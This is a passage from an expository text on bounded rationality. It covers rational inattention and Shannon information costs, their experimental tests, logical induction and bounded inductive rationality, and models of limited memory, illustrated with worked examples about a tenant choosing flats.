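Critics can object that a researcher who is free to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the simplified anchoring example, stopping after six adjustments is optimal at any cost between about 1.8 and 2.4, and stopping after four is optimal at some higher cost. We therefore can't tell from a single estimate whether the person was rational. Step 5 adds to the problem by letting researchers revise the costs when a prediction fails. Lieder and Griffiths, who call this freedom "a double-edged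 sword", recommend measuring mental capacities independently where possible, and otherwise testing a fitted model on behaviour it was not designed to explain. The experiments on time and error costs are fairly good evidence by this standard, because they tested how behaviour changes with the costs rather than only fitting a cost to one result.

The objection also limits what resource-rational analysis can say about whether people are irrational. Lieder and Griffiths describe it at one point as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people. Later they suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality, which would make it a standard for judging people. They accept that a strategy is rational in this sense only if it is optimal given people's actual limits, and that those limits are still hard to measure.

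Another objection is that the best strategy may be too hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm's results on metareasoning and Binder's on mail sorting show that finding the best way to use limited computing power can be intractable even in simple settings. Evolution and learning may not have found the best strategy, even after a long time. Lieder and Griffiths partly concede this by also defining a weaker standard, under which a strategy need only be the best given the limited information about the environment that evolution and experience have supplied. They add that people may do badly in new environments, and that there is little pressure towards the best strategy when many work almost equally well.

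There is also little pressure where mistakes have no serious consequences. Lieder and Griffiths give beliefs about astronomy as an example, and argue that a resource-rational mind should put very little effort into them even if many turn out false. That is plausible, but it means false beliefs can fit the theory as well as true ones, unless researchers establish beforehand how serious a mistake would be.

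## Choosing what to pay attention to

A person who will never act on her beliefs about astronomy can safely leave them unexamined. Her rent, health and savings matter more, and she could learn far more about each than she has time to take in. Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Between 1998 and 2006 the economist Christopher Sims developed a formal theory of how to ration attention, known as rational inattention. In this theory, agents choose what to learn by weighing how much it would improve their decisions against how much attention it would take. *Rational Inattention*, a 2023 survey by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, reports that the theory can explain why firms adjust their prices slowly to some economic shocks and quickly to others. A firm's own market is more volatile than the economy as a whole, so the firm watches its own market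 more closely.

Calculations of the value of information usually treat the source as fixed. The tenant could listen to a neighbour who was right four times in five or ignore him, but she could not make him more accurate. In Sims's model, the agent designs her own source. She can learn a lot about the rent and nothing about the noise, or get a rough idea of both, so she also chooses which mistakes to risk.

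### Paying by the nat

Sims measured information with entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of an agent's beliefs is a measure of how uncertain she is:

$$H(P)=-\sum_s P(s)\ln P(s)$$

Entropy is measured in nats. An agent who is certain of the state has an entropy of 0. If she thinks two states are equally likely, her entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

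A signal is anything she might observe that is more likely in some states than in others, such as a friend's remark or a glance at a timetable. The mutual information between the signal and the state is the amount by which the signal reduces her entropy on average:

$$I=H(P)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(P(\cdot\mid\text{signal}))\big]$$

The decision-maker can choose any signal, but each nat of mutual information between the signal and the state of the world lowers her utility by λ. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify this assumption by supposing that she learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers her utility by the same amount. The expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information.

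She should never buy two signals that lead to the same choice, because she would be paying for a distinction she does not use. Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation to take a particular option. So instead of choosing a signal and then an action, she can choose $p(a\mid s)$, the probability of taking option $a$ in state $s$. Let $p(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,p(a\mid s)$ be how often she takes $a$ overall. She maximises

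$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s P(s)\sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a)}$$

where the second double sum is the mutual information between her action and the state.

Calculus gives the solution. If she raises $p(a\mid s)$ slightly, her net payoff changes in proportion to

$$u(a,s)-\lambda\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a)}$$

In any given state, this quantity must be the same for all the options she might take. Otherwise she could gain by shifting some probability from one option to another. Calling the common value $m(s)$ and rearranging gives $p(a\mid s)=p(a)\,e^{(u(a,s)-m(s))/\lambda}$. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which fixes $m(s)$ and yields Matějka and McKay's rule:

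$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}}$$

Without the weights $p(a)$, this is the multinomial logit formula, probably the most widely used model of choice among separate options. Economists usually derive it by assuming that people's valuations contain random noise with a particular distribution, but Matějka and McKay point out that there is no clear reason to choose that distribution. In their derivation, the formula follows from the cost of information. If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule is the ordinary logit. An option that looked promising gets a larger weight, which has the same effect as adding $\lambda\ln p(a)$ to its utility in every state. As the cost of information rises, the agent relies less on what the options are worth and more on how they looked at the start.

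The weights are part of the solution, so she cannot simply plug them in. For every option she sometimes takes, they must satisfy

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}}=1$$

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy added the condition that, for an option she ignores, the same sum must be at most 1.

### A choice between two flats

Suppose the tenant is down to two flats, exactly one of which would suit her. The right flat is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and a nat of information costs 0.5. If she thinks the two equally likely to be right, the weights are equal, and she picks the right flat with probability

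$$\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5}+e^{0}}=\frac{7.389}{8.389}=0.881$$

Her entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.365 nats, so she gains 0.328 nats of information, which takes 0.164 off her payoff. Her expected payoff after that deduction is 0.717, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Either doubling the value of the right flat or halving the deduction per nat would lead her to choose correctly 98.2 per cent of the time.

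Her starting beliefs change how much she learns:

| Chance beforehand that flat A is right | How often she takes A | How often she is right | Information bought (nats) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88.1% | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 70% | 76% | 88.1% | 0.246 | 0.758 |
| 85% | 96% | 88.1% | 0.057 | 0.852 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.900 |

If she starts less than 88.1 per cent sure of either flat, she learns just enough to become 88.1 per cent sure of one of them. A better initial hunch then saves her money without making her more accurate. If she is already more than 88.1 per cent sure, she learns nothing and takes the likelier flat. The condition for ignored options gives the same threshold. If she always takes flat A, which is right with probability $\pi$, she keeps ignoring flat B as long as $\pi e^{-2}+(1-\pi)e^{2}\le 1$, which holds when $\pi$ is at least 0.881.

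### Options that attract no attention

An agent can ignore an option even though it is sometimes the best. Matějka and McKay describe a commuter who can take a train worth 0.5 for certain, a red bus or a blue bus. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. Suppose each nat of information she acquires lowers her payoff by 0.4, and the buses' speeds have a correlation of −0.4, so that one tends to be fast when the other is slow. Both are slow 15 per cent of the time, and the train would then be best. But the commuter never takes it, because she does better by using all her attention to find out which bus is faster.

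If she knows instead that the buses always run at the same speed, she treats them as one option. This answers an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu made to the ordinary logit in 1960. Suppose a commuter takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The logit formula then gives each vehicle a third of her trips, so it predicts that she takes the train less often, even though the new bus gives her no reason to. A rationally inattentive commuter still takes the train half the time.

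An agent that can choose from a continuous range of actions may still use only a few. A shop could charge any price, but Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that it may do best to alternate between a regular price and a sale price. The shop then only needs to find out which of the two suits current conditions, and doesn't waste attention on small adjustments.

Adding an option can also make a person more likely to choose one she already had. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, turned this prediction into a laboratory test. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal chances. They could count for as long as they liked. They then chose an option that paid points, each of which raised their chance of winning a cash prize. One version of the test used these payoffs:

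| Option | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 55 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

Perfect knowledge of the balls is worth only 2.5 points on average when A and B are the only options, but 27.5 when C is also available. An agent who gives up 20 points per nat of information would never choose B if C were absent. If C were available, she would study the screen, often conclude that there are 51 red balls, and choose B about 49 per cent of the time.

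Someone who looked only at her choices could mistake a change in attention for a change in tastes. If tastes merely varied at random while attention stayed the same, though, adding a new option could never make people choose an old one more often. The participants' behaviour clearly contradicted this prediction and broadly fitted rational inattention.

### Does attention follow the reward?

Researchers can't observe what a person learned or what it cost her. But Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, found that some cost of information could explain her choices if and only if they meet two conditions. First, she uses what she knows, so that across the occasions when she chose a given option, no alternative would have given her a higher average payoff. Second, she could not have raised her total payoff by swapping the ways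 she gathered information between different problems.

In their example of a violation, a person guesses which of two equally likely states is the true one. In the high-stakes problem, a right guess pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and she is right two-thirds of the time. In the low-stakes problem, a right guess pays 10 in either state, and she is right three-quarters of the time. She earns an average of 10 on the high-stakes problem and 7.5 on the low-stakes one, or 17.5 in total. If she had swapped the attention she gave to each problem, she would have averaged 11.25 and 6.67, or about 17.9 in total. The swap would not have changed her total cost of attention, so no cost function can explain why she didn't make it.

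Dean and Neligh applied these conditions to a task with the same 49 or 51 red balls, in which a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Here the conditions require only that participants do better than chance and become no less accurate as the reward rises. In the 2018 version of the paper, they report that 81 per cent of participants did not significantly violate either condition. This supports the idea that people adjust their attention to the stakes, although the test is easy to pass.

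Shannon's measure makes a much stricter prediction. The odds of a right answer should be $e^{r/\lambda}$ to 1, where $r$ is the reward, so one observed accuracy determines λ and with it all the others. The table compares the participants' overall accuracy with what the formula gives when λ fits the lowest or the highest reward:

| Points for a right answer | Observed accuracy | Prediction with λ fitted at 5 points | Prediction with λ fitted at 95 points |
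|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 61% |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Participants were fairly careful when almost nothing was at stake and only slightly more careful when a lot was. Averages could exaggerate this pattern if a few people always counted and the others never did, but Dean and Neligh found that individuals also typically responded less to higher stakes than Shannon costs predict.

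Another of their experiments varied the starting odds, as in the table of flats. Shannon costs imply that participants should end up equally sure whatever the odds, or stop looking once the odds are lopsided enough. The evidence on this was mixed. In a further test, participants judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off, with up to twenty possible numbers. Under Shannon costs only payoffs matter, so a person should be as likely to err with 60 red balls as with 51. But participants found it easier to tell 60 from 50 than 51 from 50.

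The response to rewards was small, but it is evidence against Sims's 2003 assumption that attention has a fixed capacity. An agent with a fixed capacity can redirect her attention when rewards change but cannot increase it. Matějka and McKay instead let her increase it, but deduct from her payoff for the attention she uses. Game theorists face a similar choice between limiting a player's computation and deducting for it. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) derived a test of fixed capacity. If capacity is fixed, an agent can never do better in one problem by looking at it the way she looked at another. In the task with the balls, her accuracy would have to be the same at every reward. Participants who stood to win 5 points earned 3.34 on average, but would have earned 3.55 with the care they took when 40 points were at stake.

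That difference is small but statistically reliable. Caplin and colleagues found similar failures in experiments on recognising shapes and counting balls, but no strong evidence against a fixed capacity when participants judged the size of an angle. A person can always count more carefully, but looking longer at an angle may soon stop helping. Whether attention is better modelled with a charge or a fixed limit therefore seems to depend on the task.

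### Costs that fit the experiments better

Dean and Neligh's data indicate that a better cost function would make the marginal cost of accuracy rise more steeply than Shannon's measure does. A person should increase her accuracy until its marginal cost equals the reward. Participants stopped at 67 per cent accuracy when the reward was 5 points and at 75 per cent when it was 95 points, so the marginal cost must be about 19 times as high at the second level as at the first. With Shannon's measure, it is only about 55 per cent higher.

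Economists have therefore turned to wider families of costs. A posterior-separable cost puts a price $K$ on each belief the agent might end up with, and averages it over the signals:

$$C=\sum_{\text{signals}}P(\text{signal})\,K\big(P(\cdot\mid\text{signal})\big)$$

The function $K$ can be any convex function, which roughly means that it is higher for more definite beliefs. Shannon's measure is one example. With other functions, marginal costs rise faster, or telling similar states apart has a higher cost. Dean and Neligh got the best fit by combining these features. They grouped neighbouring numbers of balls, making numbers in the same group harder to distinguish, and either replaced Shannon's entropy or applied a nonlinear function to the mutual information.

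Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, offer a version for states that fall into groups, which they call nested Shannon entropy. The agent first learns which group contains the true state and then learns about the states within it. They also propose a still wider family of costs. In one simple case, the cost measures how far the agent's choice probabilities in each state depart from a common benchmark $\alpha$:

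$$C=\min_{\alpha}\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \alpha(a)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\alpha(a)}\right)$$

With $\phi(x)=x\ln x-x+1$, the cost is Shannon mutual information, and the best benchmark is how often the agent takes each option overall. With other convex functions $\phi$, accuracy can rise more slowly with the reward. Of these costs, only mutual information is posterior-separable.

There is evidence that even posterior-separable costs are too restrictive. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) had 600 people guess whether a grid of 225 balls, always split 115 to 110, contained more orange or more purple ones. People paid $1.25 for each right answer were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those paid $0.05. Another 393 people then studied such grids, knowing they would see one of these earlier guesses before giving their final answer.

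Under posterior-separable costs, which include Shannon's, such a person should either study the grid and ignore the earlier guess, or follow that guess without studying the grid. Studying the grid is a waste if it leaves her less sure than the earlier guess would, since she will follow the guess anyway. If it leaves her surer, the guess cannot change her mind. Yet 20 per cent of people who had counted for at least ten seconds changed their answer when the earlier guess contradicted it. They were also no more attentive when the earlier guesser had been poorly paid, although the theory predicts they should be.

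Participants might have failed to look harder because they misunderstood other people. Only 55 per cent expected the better-paid group to be more accurate. Misjudging the earlier guess does not explain the switching, though, because the prediction holds however accurate a person thinks that guess is. A likelier explanation for the switching is that people can't design their signals freely. Someone counting balls can't decide in advance how sure she will be afterwards, and if she loses her place halfway through, it is sensible to give some weight to another person's guess. Dasaratha and He conclude that a rational model of these choices would have to give up either posterior-separable costs or complete freedom in choosing signals.

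Allowing more kinds of cost function lets a theory fit more behaviour, but it then predicts less. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) shows that, without assumptions about how people can acquire information, a typical economic setting places no restrictions on the kind of information they end up with. Such assumptions are hard to verify. Resource-rational analysis has the same problem, because a researcher can often find costs that make a given behaviour optimal. But rational inattention still restricts how a person's choices change from one problem to another. In Caplin and Dean's example, no cost function could explain the two sets of guesses together.

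### Attention outside the laboratory

Unlike participants in a ball-counting experiment, who can't know the count beforehand, people taking a survey may already know the information they will be shown. In a common type of randomised trial, researchers ask people what they believe about, for example, inflation, show some of them the official figure and then ask again. The treatment effect is the share of the gap between their initial belief and the official figure that people close. People who care more about inflation have more reason to read the figure carefully, but they also already know more about it.

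Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, in *Rational inattention during an RCT*, work out which effect is stronger in a mathematical model with Shannon costs, where information is easier to absorb during the survey than in daily life. Among people who follow inflation all the time, those who care more respond less to the figure. This holds only if today's information is still useful tomorrow; otherwise the two effects cancel exactly. The difference can be small. With their illustrative values, doubling the importance of being informed from 1.5 to 3 lowers the treatment effect from about 30 to 28 per cent. If people could not have learned the information before the survey, or did not bother to, those who care more respond more.

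The model fits the finding of Michael Weber and colleagues that such treatments have less effect when inflation is high. Weber's group explains this with a different model, in which people can learn the official rate exactly at a fixed cost, so the finding does not settle which model is right. It does cast doubt on the common reading that people who barely react to a figure are inattentive, since they may have been following the subject closely for months.

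The effort of paying attention may keep people from taking online jobs they would want. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Hanqi Wang (2026) estimated information costs from choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers pick short paid tasks. The costs were close to zero when a description specified both the kind of work and the amount. Workers took a task 2.6 per cent of the time on average at the estimated costs, and 12.9 per cent of the time in simulations with information costs set to zero. Higher pay made much less difference. The simulations assume Shannon costs, so the laboratory results are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

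### The price of departing from a default

A formula much like Matějka and McKay's also describes agents who do not need to learn anything. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, sets out this approach, citing work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun from 2013. The agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability that she takes each option out of habit. She can switch to another policy $p$, but pays more the further it departs from the default. She maximises

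$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The solution is

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Physicists call the corresponding quantity free energy, and $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature. The agent takes the best option when $\beta$ is very large, because changing the policy then carries almost no penalty, and she keeps to her habits when $\beta$ is close to zero.

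With $\beta=2$, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, and an even default, the tenant takes the right flat 88.1 per cent of the time, exactly as before. The two models differ if she already knows which flat is right. A rationally inattentive agent has nothing left to learn, so she incurs no penalty and always takes that flat. The free-energy agent still takes the wrong one 11.9 per cent of the time, because she is penalised for departing from her default.

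The two models also differ in where the default comes from. In rational inattention, the weights $p(a)$ are how often the agent takes each option overall, and she finds them by solving her problem. In the free-energy model, the default can be any habit. Suppose each flat is equally likely to be right, but her habit is to take A only one time in ten. She then takes A 45 per cent of the time when A is right, and B 98.5 per cent of the time when B is right. Overall, she is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 88.1 per cent for the rationally inattentive tenant. If she could choose her default in advance, she would make it even, and the two models would agree. The free-energy model therefore suits someone whose habits no longer fit her situation, such as a driver who knows she has moved house but still takes the turning for her old street.

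## Beliefs of agents who cannot work everything out

Suppose someone offers the tenant a bet on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The definition of π settles the answer, so she has nothing to observe, but she has not done the calculation. Savage noticed that under his theory she would have to do it, however much work it took. Good's type II standard does not require this, but it doesn't specify what odds she should accept. A probability of one in ten seems right, but ordinary probability theory allows only 1 for anything that follows from a definition and 0 for anything that contradicts it.

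*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the tenant must be as sure of the 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires her to give the 7 a probability of 0.

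Her doubt is a case of logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what known facts imply. She could settle it just by thinking, unlike her doubt about the tram.

The standard argument for the laws of probability does not help the tenant either. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the tram runs, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, she would pay 1.10 dollars for a certain return of one dollar. She avoids such losses if her probabilities obey the laws. But suppose she charges 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7, and it is a 7. She loses 90 cents in every possible state of the world, because the digit is the same in all of them, and the bookmaker only needed to know more arithmetic than she did.

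### Weakening the laws

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Good (1983), is to have the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but does not tell her enough to work it out. She can then be unsure what the accomplice knows without breaking any law of probability. This gives her consistent odds, but for a guessing game about the accomplice rather than for a claim about π.

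Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane keep the old standard and measure how far people fall short of it. In a simple version, a bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 7 may buy or sell, at the tenant's prices, one ticket on each of the ten possible digits. The ticket on the correct digit pays 1 dollar. If the tenant prices every ticket at 10 cents, he buys the ticket on the 7 from her and sells her the other nine, and she loses 1.80 dollars. If she has worked out that the digit is odd, and prices the five odd digits at 20 cents each and the rest at zero, she loses 1.60 dollars. If she is certain that it is a 3, she loses 2 dollars. Partial work can therefore improve her score, but only someone who knows the digit can calculate the score, so she can't use it to choose her prices. A person who is certain of the 7 for no reason also gets a perfect score.

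Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, weakened the laws of probability, as Good had done in another way in 1950. In Hacking's approach, an implication constrains the tenant's probabilities only once she knows about it. She may give each digit one chance in ten until she has done the calculation. But if she has noticed that 7 is odd, she must not consider a 7 more likely than an odd digit.

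Hacking's rule permits the sensible answer, but it also permits her to be 99 per cent sure of a 7 without any evidence. Mathematicians need more guidance. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were inclined to trust the twin prime conjecture more, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by two. Hacking's rule does not determine whether their trust should have increased, or by how much.

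### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues look for such guidance in a weaker ban on Dutch books. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day $n$, anyone can buy or sell a ticket on the claim $\phi$ at the price $P_n(\phi)$, and the ticket is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves theorems one after another. A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far.

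Suppose the price of a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has by then spent 4.50 dollars on nine tickets that, without a proof, could have been worthless. After that, every ticket is worth a dollar. By day 1,000 the trader has made a profit of 500 dollars without ever risking more than 4.50.

To define this kind of success, let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash. Let $W$ be any assignment of true and false to all claims that fits, by simple logic, what the background process has proved by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the values

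$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)$$

taken over every day $n$ and every such $W$, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no trader can exploit if its program runs in polynomial time. The bookmaker who happens to know one digit of π is therefore no threat, since he wins a dollar at most. A bookmaker with a fast method that makes money again and again is one.

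A trader can profit from a ticket that never pays out. Suppose the background process can prove "φ or ψ" but can never prove either claim alone. A trader who buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each pays 5 dollars. After the proof of "φ or ψ", the tickets are together worth at least 10 dollars under any remaining assignment of truth values. Traders could exploit prices that kept ignoring such connections.

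*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, states the main theorem that logical inductors exist for every background process. The algorithm relies on finding, for any single trader, prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It lists all the fast traders and combines their orders into those of one large trader, which includes more of them every day. It then sets each day's prices so that the large trader has nothing to gain.

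Such prices might not exist if a trader could react abruptly. For example, suppose a claim is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. On a series of such claims, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents.

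Many other results can be proved by describing a trader who would get rich if they were false. If the price of a claim swung up and down forever, a trader could get rich by repeatedly buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. The final prices obey all the laws of probability. They also stay strictly between 0 and 1 for claims that the background process can neither prove nor refute.

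The more surprising results concern claims that are still unproved. If a fast program can write out a series of theorems $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, then $P_n(\phi_n)$ approaches 1, even if the proof of $\phi_n$ appears long after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell a ticket on each new digit and gain about 5 cents per ticket on average.

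This justifies the tenant's one in ten, but only as part of a long run of similar bets. The price for any single digit eventually goes to 0 or 1, when the proof arrives. Until then it could be almost anything, because changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a series from being a logical inductor. A logical inductor could price a bet on the 87,653rd digit at 99 cents for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It wastes computing power, its known guarantees about speed are poor, and it does not select which questions to work on.

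### Judging advice by its results

Prices alone don't resolve the difficulties a bettor faces when she also has to act. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar test to choices. In each round $t$, their agent picks an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. She also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each round and predict a reward $h_t$ for it.

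The theory makes two demands on her. Her estimates must not be too high on average, so as the number of rounds $T$ grows,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

must end up at zero or below. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting more than her own estimate, she needs a reason to ignore it. She must follow its recommendation in some set $M$ of test rounds, and its total score in those rounds,

$$\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t)$$

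must fall without limit.

Suppose that in each round she can take a fixed payment or bet on a distant binary digit of π, a new one each time. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The fixed payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and she can't predict the digits better than a coin toss. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and predicts exactly that amount. Its score never falls, so she must eventually estimate at least the payment in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts 0.49. It gains about 0.01 per test, so her estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. Similar hypotheses that predict 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum to 0.5 in the limit.

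Her estimates must therefore average at least 0.55, the average of 0.5 and 0.6. Since she may not overestimate, she must also earn that much on average. Always taking the payment earns an average of 0.45 and always betting earns 0.5, so she has to bet when the payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.6, with increasingly rare exceptions. A hypothesis that predicts 0.7 for the bet loses about 0.2 per test, and she can keep rejecting it.

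The theory also covers choices that a logically omniscient agent could not make consistently. Suppose an agent can either take 0.5 for certain or open a box. The box contains 1 if her decision procedure, faced with this choice, takes the 0.5, and is empty otherwise. If she knew she would take the 0.5, she would prefer the box, and if she knew she would open the box, she would prefer the 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns from the rewards she gets. The box is empty whenever she opens it, while the hypothesis that recommends the 0.5 always predicts the reward correctly, so she learns to take the 0.5.

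Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has a budget and receives small allowances to top it up. It bids the reward it predicts, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward run out of money. The agent runs slightly slower than the programs it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that it cannot in general avoid this.

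Bounded optimality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, requires the best program a machine can run, which may be very hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues can write down their agent for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, but they guarantee only that it eventually behaves well. It need not accept even odds on the first digit, or the thousandth. Their standard is also loose when agents interact. Two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma may settle into cooperating nearly all the time, even though each is concerned only with the current round.

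### Evidence that is too hard to interpret

Everyday evidence can raise the same problem as bets on π. An investor may know how a company's accountants and auditors produce its reports without knowing how probable a given report would be if the company were failing. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies agents who know the program that produces a signal but are not given the probability of each signal in each state.

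The tenant will do better with the far flat if the tram is more than 60 per cent likely to run. Say a website runs a published program on confidential planning data and some random numbers, then shows a green or a red light. Suppose that, given a green light, the probability that the tram will run is

$$(1-z)\times 0.59+z\times 0.61$$

where $z$ is the share of possible inputs that make a certain logical formula in the program true. She should take the far flat only if $z$ is more than one half. Deciding whether most inputs make a formula true is a standard hard problem, for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If they are right, Liu proved, a fast procedure that always finds the best option exists only when one option is best in every state, so that the agent can ignore the evidence. Two possible signals are enough to make the task hard.

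In this example a mistake would matter very little, since the two flats are almost equally good when the probability is near 0.6. But a good approximation isn't enough if the tenant wants a guarantee after every signal. She can get at least 60 per cent of the best available utility by always taking the near flat, whether or not the tram runs. Liu proved that no fast procedure can guarantee a higher share after every signal, unless all problems in NP have fast solutions. A green light might reveal for certain that the tram will run, but only to someone who could solve a hard puzzle about the program. The figure of 60 per cent depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set, which is arbitrary. For any zero that leaves no utility negative, though, the limit on that share is what she could secure without looking at the light.

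She can do better if she wants good results on average and the program has few possible signals. She can run the program a few thousand times with the tram running and a few thousand times with it closed, count the green lights, and act on the frequencies. Liu shows that this comes close to the best average result with high probability. If the program has very many possible signals, she would never see most of them in her trials, and in the worst case she cannot achieve even a good average. As with other hardness results, easier programs may be common in practice.

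### A small memory

An agent may understand each piece of evidence but be unable to remember it all. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, models an agent with a fixed number of memory states. The world is either good or bad, and this does not change. In each period, the agent sees a signal, moves to another memory state or stays in the same one, and forgets the signal. Each period there is a small chance that the process ends and the agent has to decide based on the current memory state. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind.

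As Halpern and colleagues describe the result, the best such agent ignores all but two kinds of signal, the strongest for each condition. A small example shows why. Suppose the tenant is trying to judge whether her landlord is reliable, and each week brings one event:

| Event | Reliable landlord | Unreliable landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt repair | 40% | 10% |
| Friendly message | 30% | 20% |
| Slow reply | 20% | 30% |
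| Broken promise | 10% | 40% |

Suppose an agent can retain only one of two impressions of someone, "reliable" or "unreliable". If she updates her impression after every event, it reflects only the latest week, and she is right 70 per cent of the time. If she updates it only after prompt repairs and broken promises, it reflects the latest strong event, and in the long run she is right 80 per cent of the time. A friendly message is also informative, but she can record it only by replacing an impression based on stronger evidence.

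The best agent's memory states form a line from "surely good" to "surely bad". A strong signal may move her one step along it, but she is very unlikely to leave either end. With three states, the tenant would have to guess whenever she was in the neutral middle one. If she always moved one step after a strong event, she would be right about 86 per cent of the time. If she leaves an end state after only one in ten of the events that contradict it, she is right about 93 per cent of the time, because she spends much less time in the middle.

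This reluctance can lead people who see the same evidence to opposite decisions. Halpern and colleagues number five memory states from 0, which favours "good", to 4, which favours "bad". Suppose the truth is "bad", and two people start in states 1 and 2. Some early evidence misleadingly points to "good", so they move to states 0 and 1. When later evidence points to "bad", the first person is stuck in state 0, while the second moves along to state 4. They reach opposite decisions although they started only one state apart. In Halpern and colleagues' own account of polarisation, people stop reading because reading takes effort. In this example they take in every signal, and the order of the signals divides them.

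The explanation works only for questions whose answers stay the same. Halpern and colleagues also studied a world that has a one in a thousand chance each round of changing from good to bad or back. The agent can play safe for 0, or take a risk that pays 1 in good times and loses 1 in bad times. She gets signals only while taking the risk. Getting stuck at one end would now be a mistake, since she has to notice when the world changes. A simple agent with about five memory states can earn more than 0.4 per round by reacting only to the strongest signals and occasionally trying the risk again after playing safe. If she always knew whether times were good or bad, she would earn 0.5.

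### Beliefs that feel good

So far the agent has wanted accurate beliefs but lacked the means to get them. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker considered a person who also benefits from being too optimistic, because people enjoy looking forward to good things. Optimism makes the present more pleasant but leads to worse decisions, so they asked which beliefs would give a person the highest well-being over her whole life.

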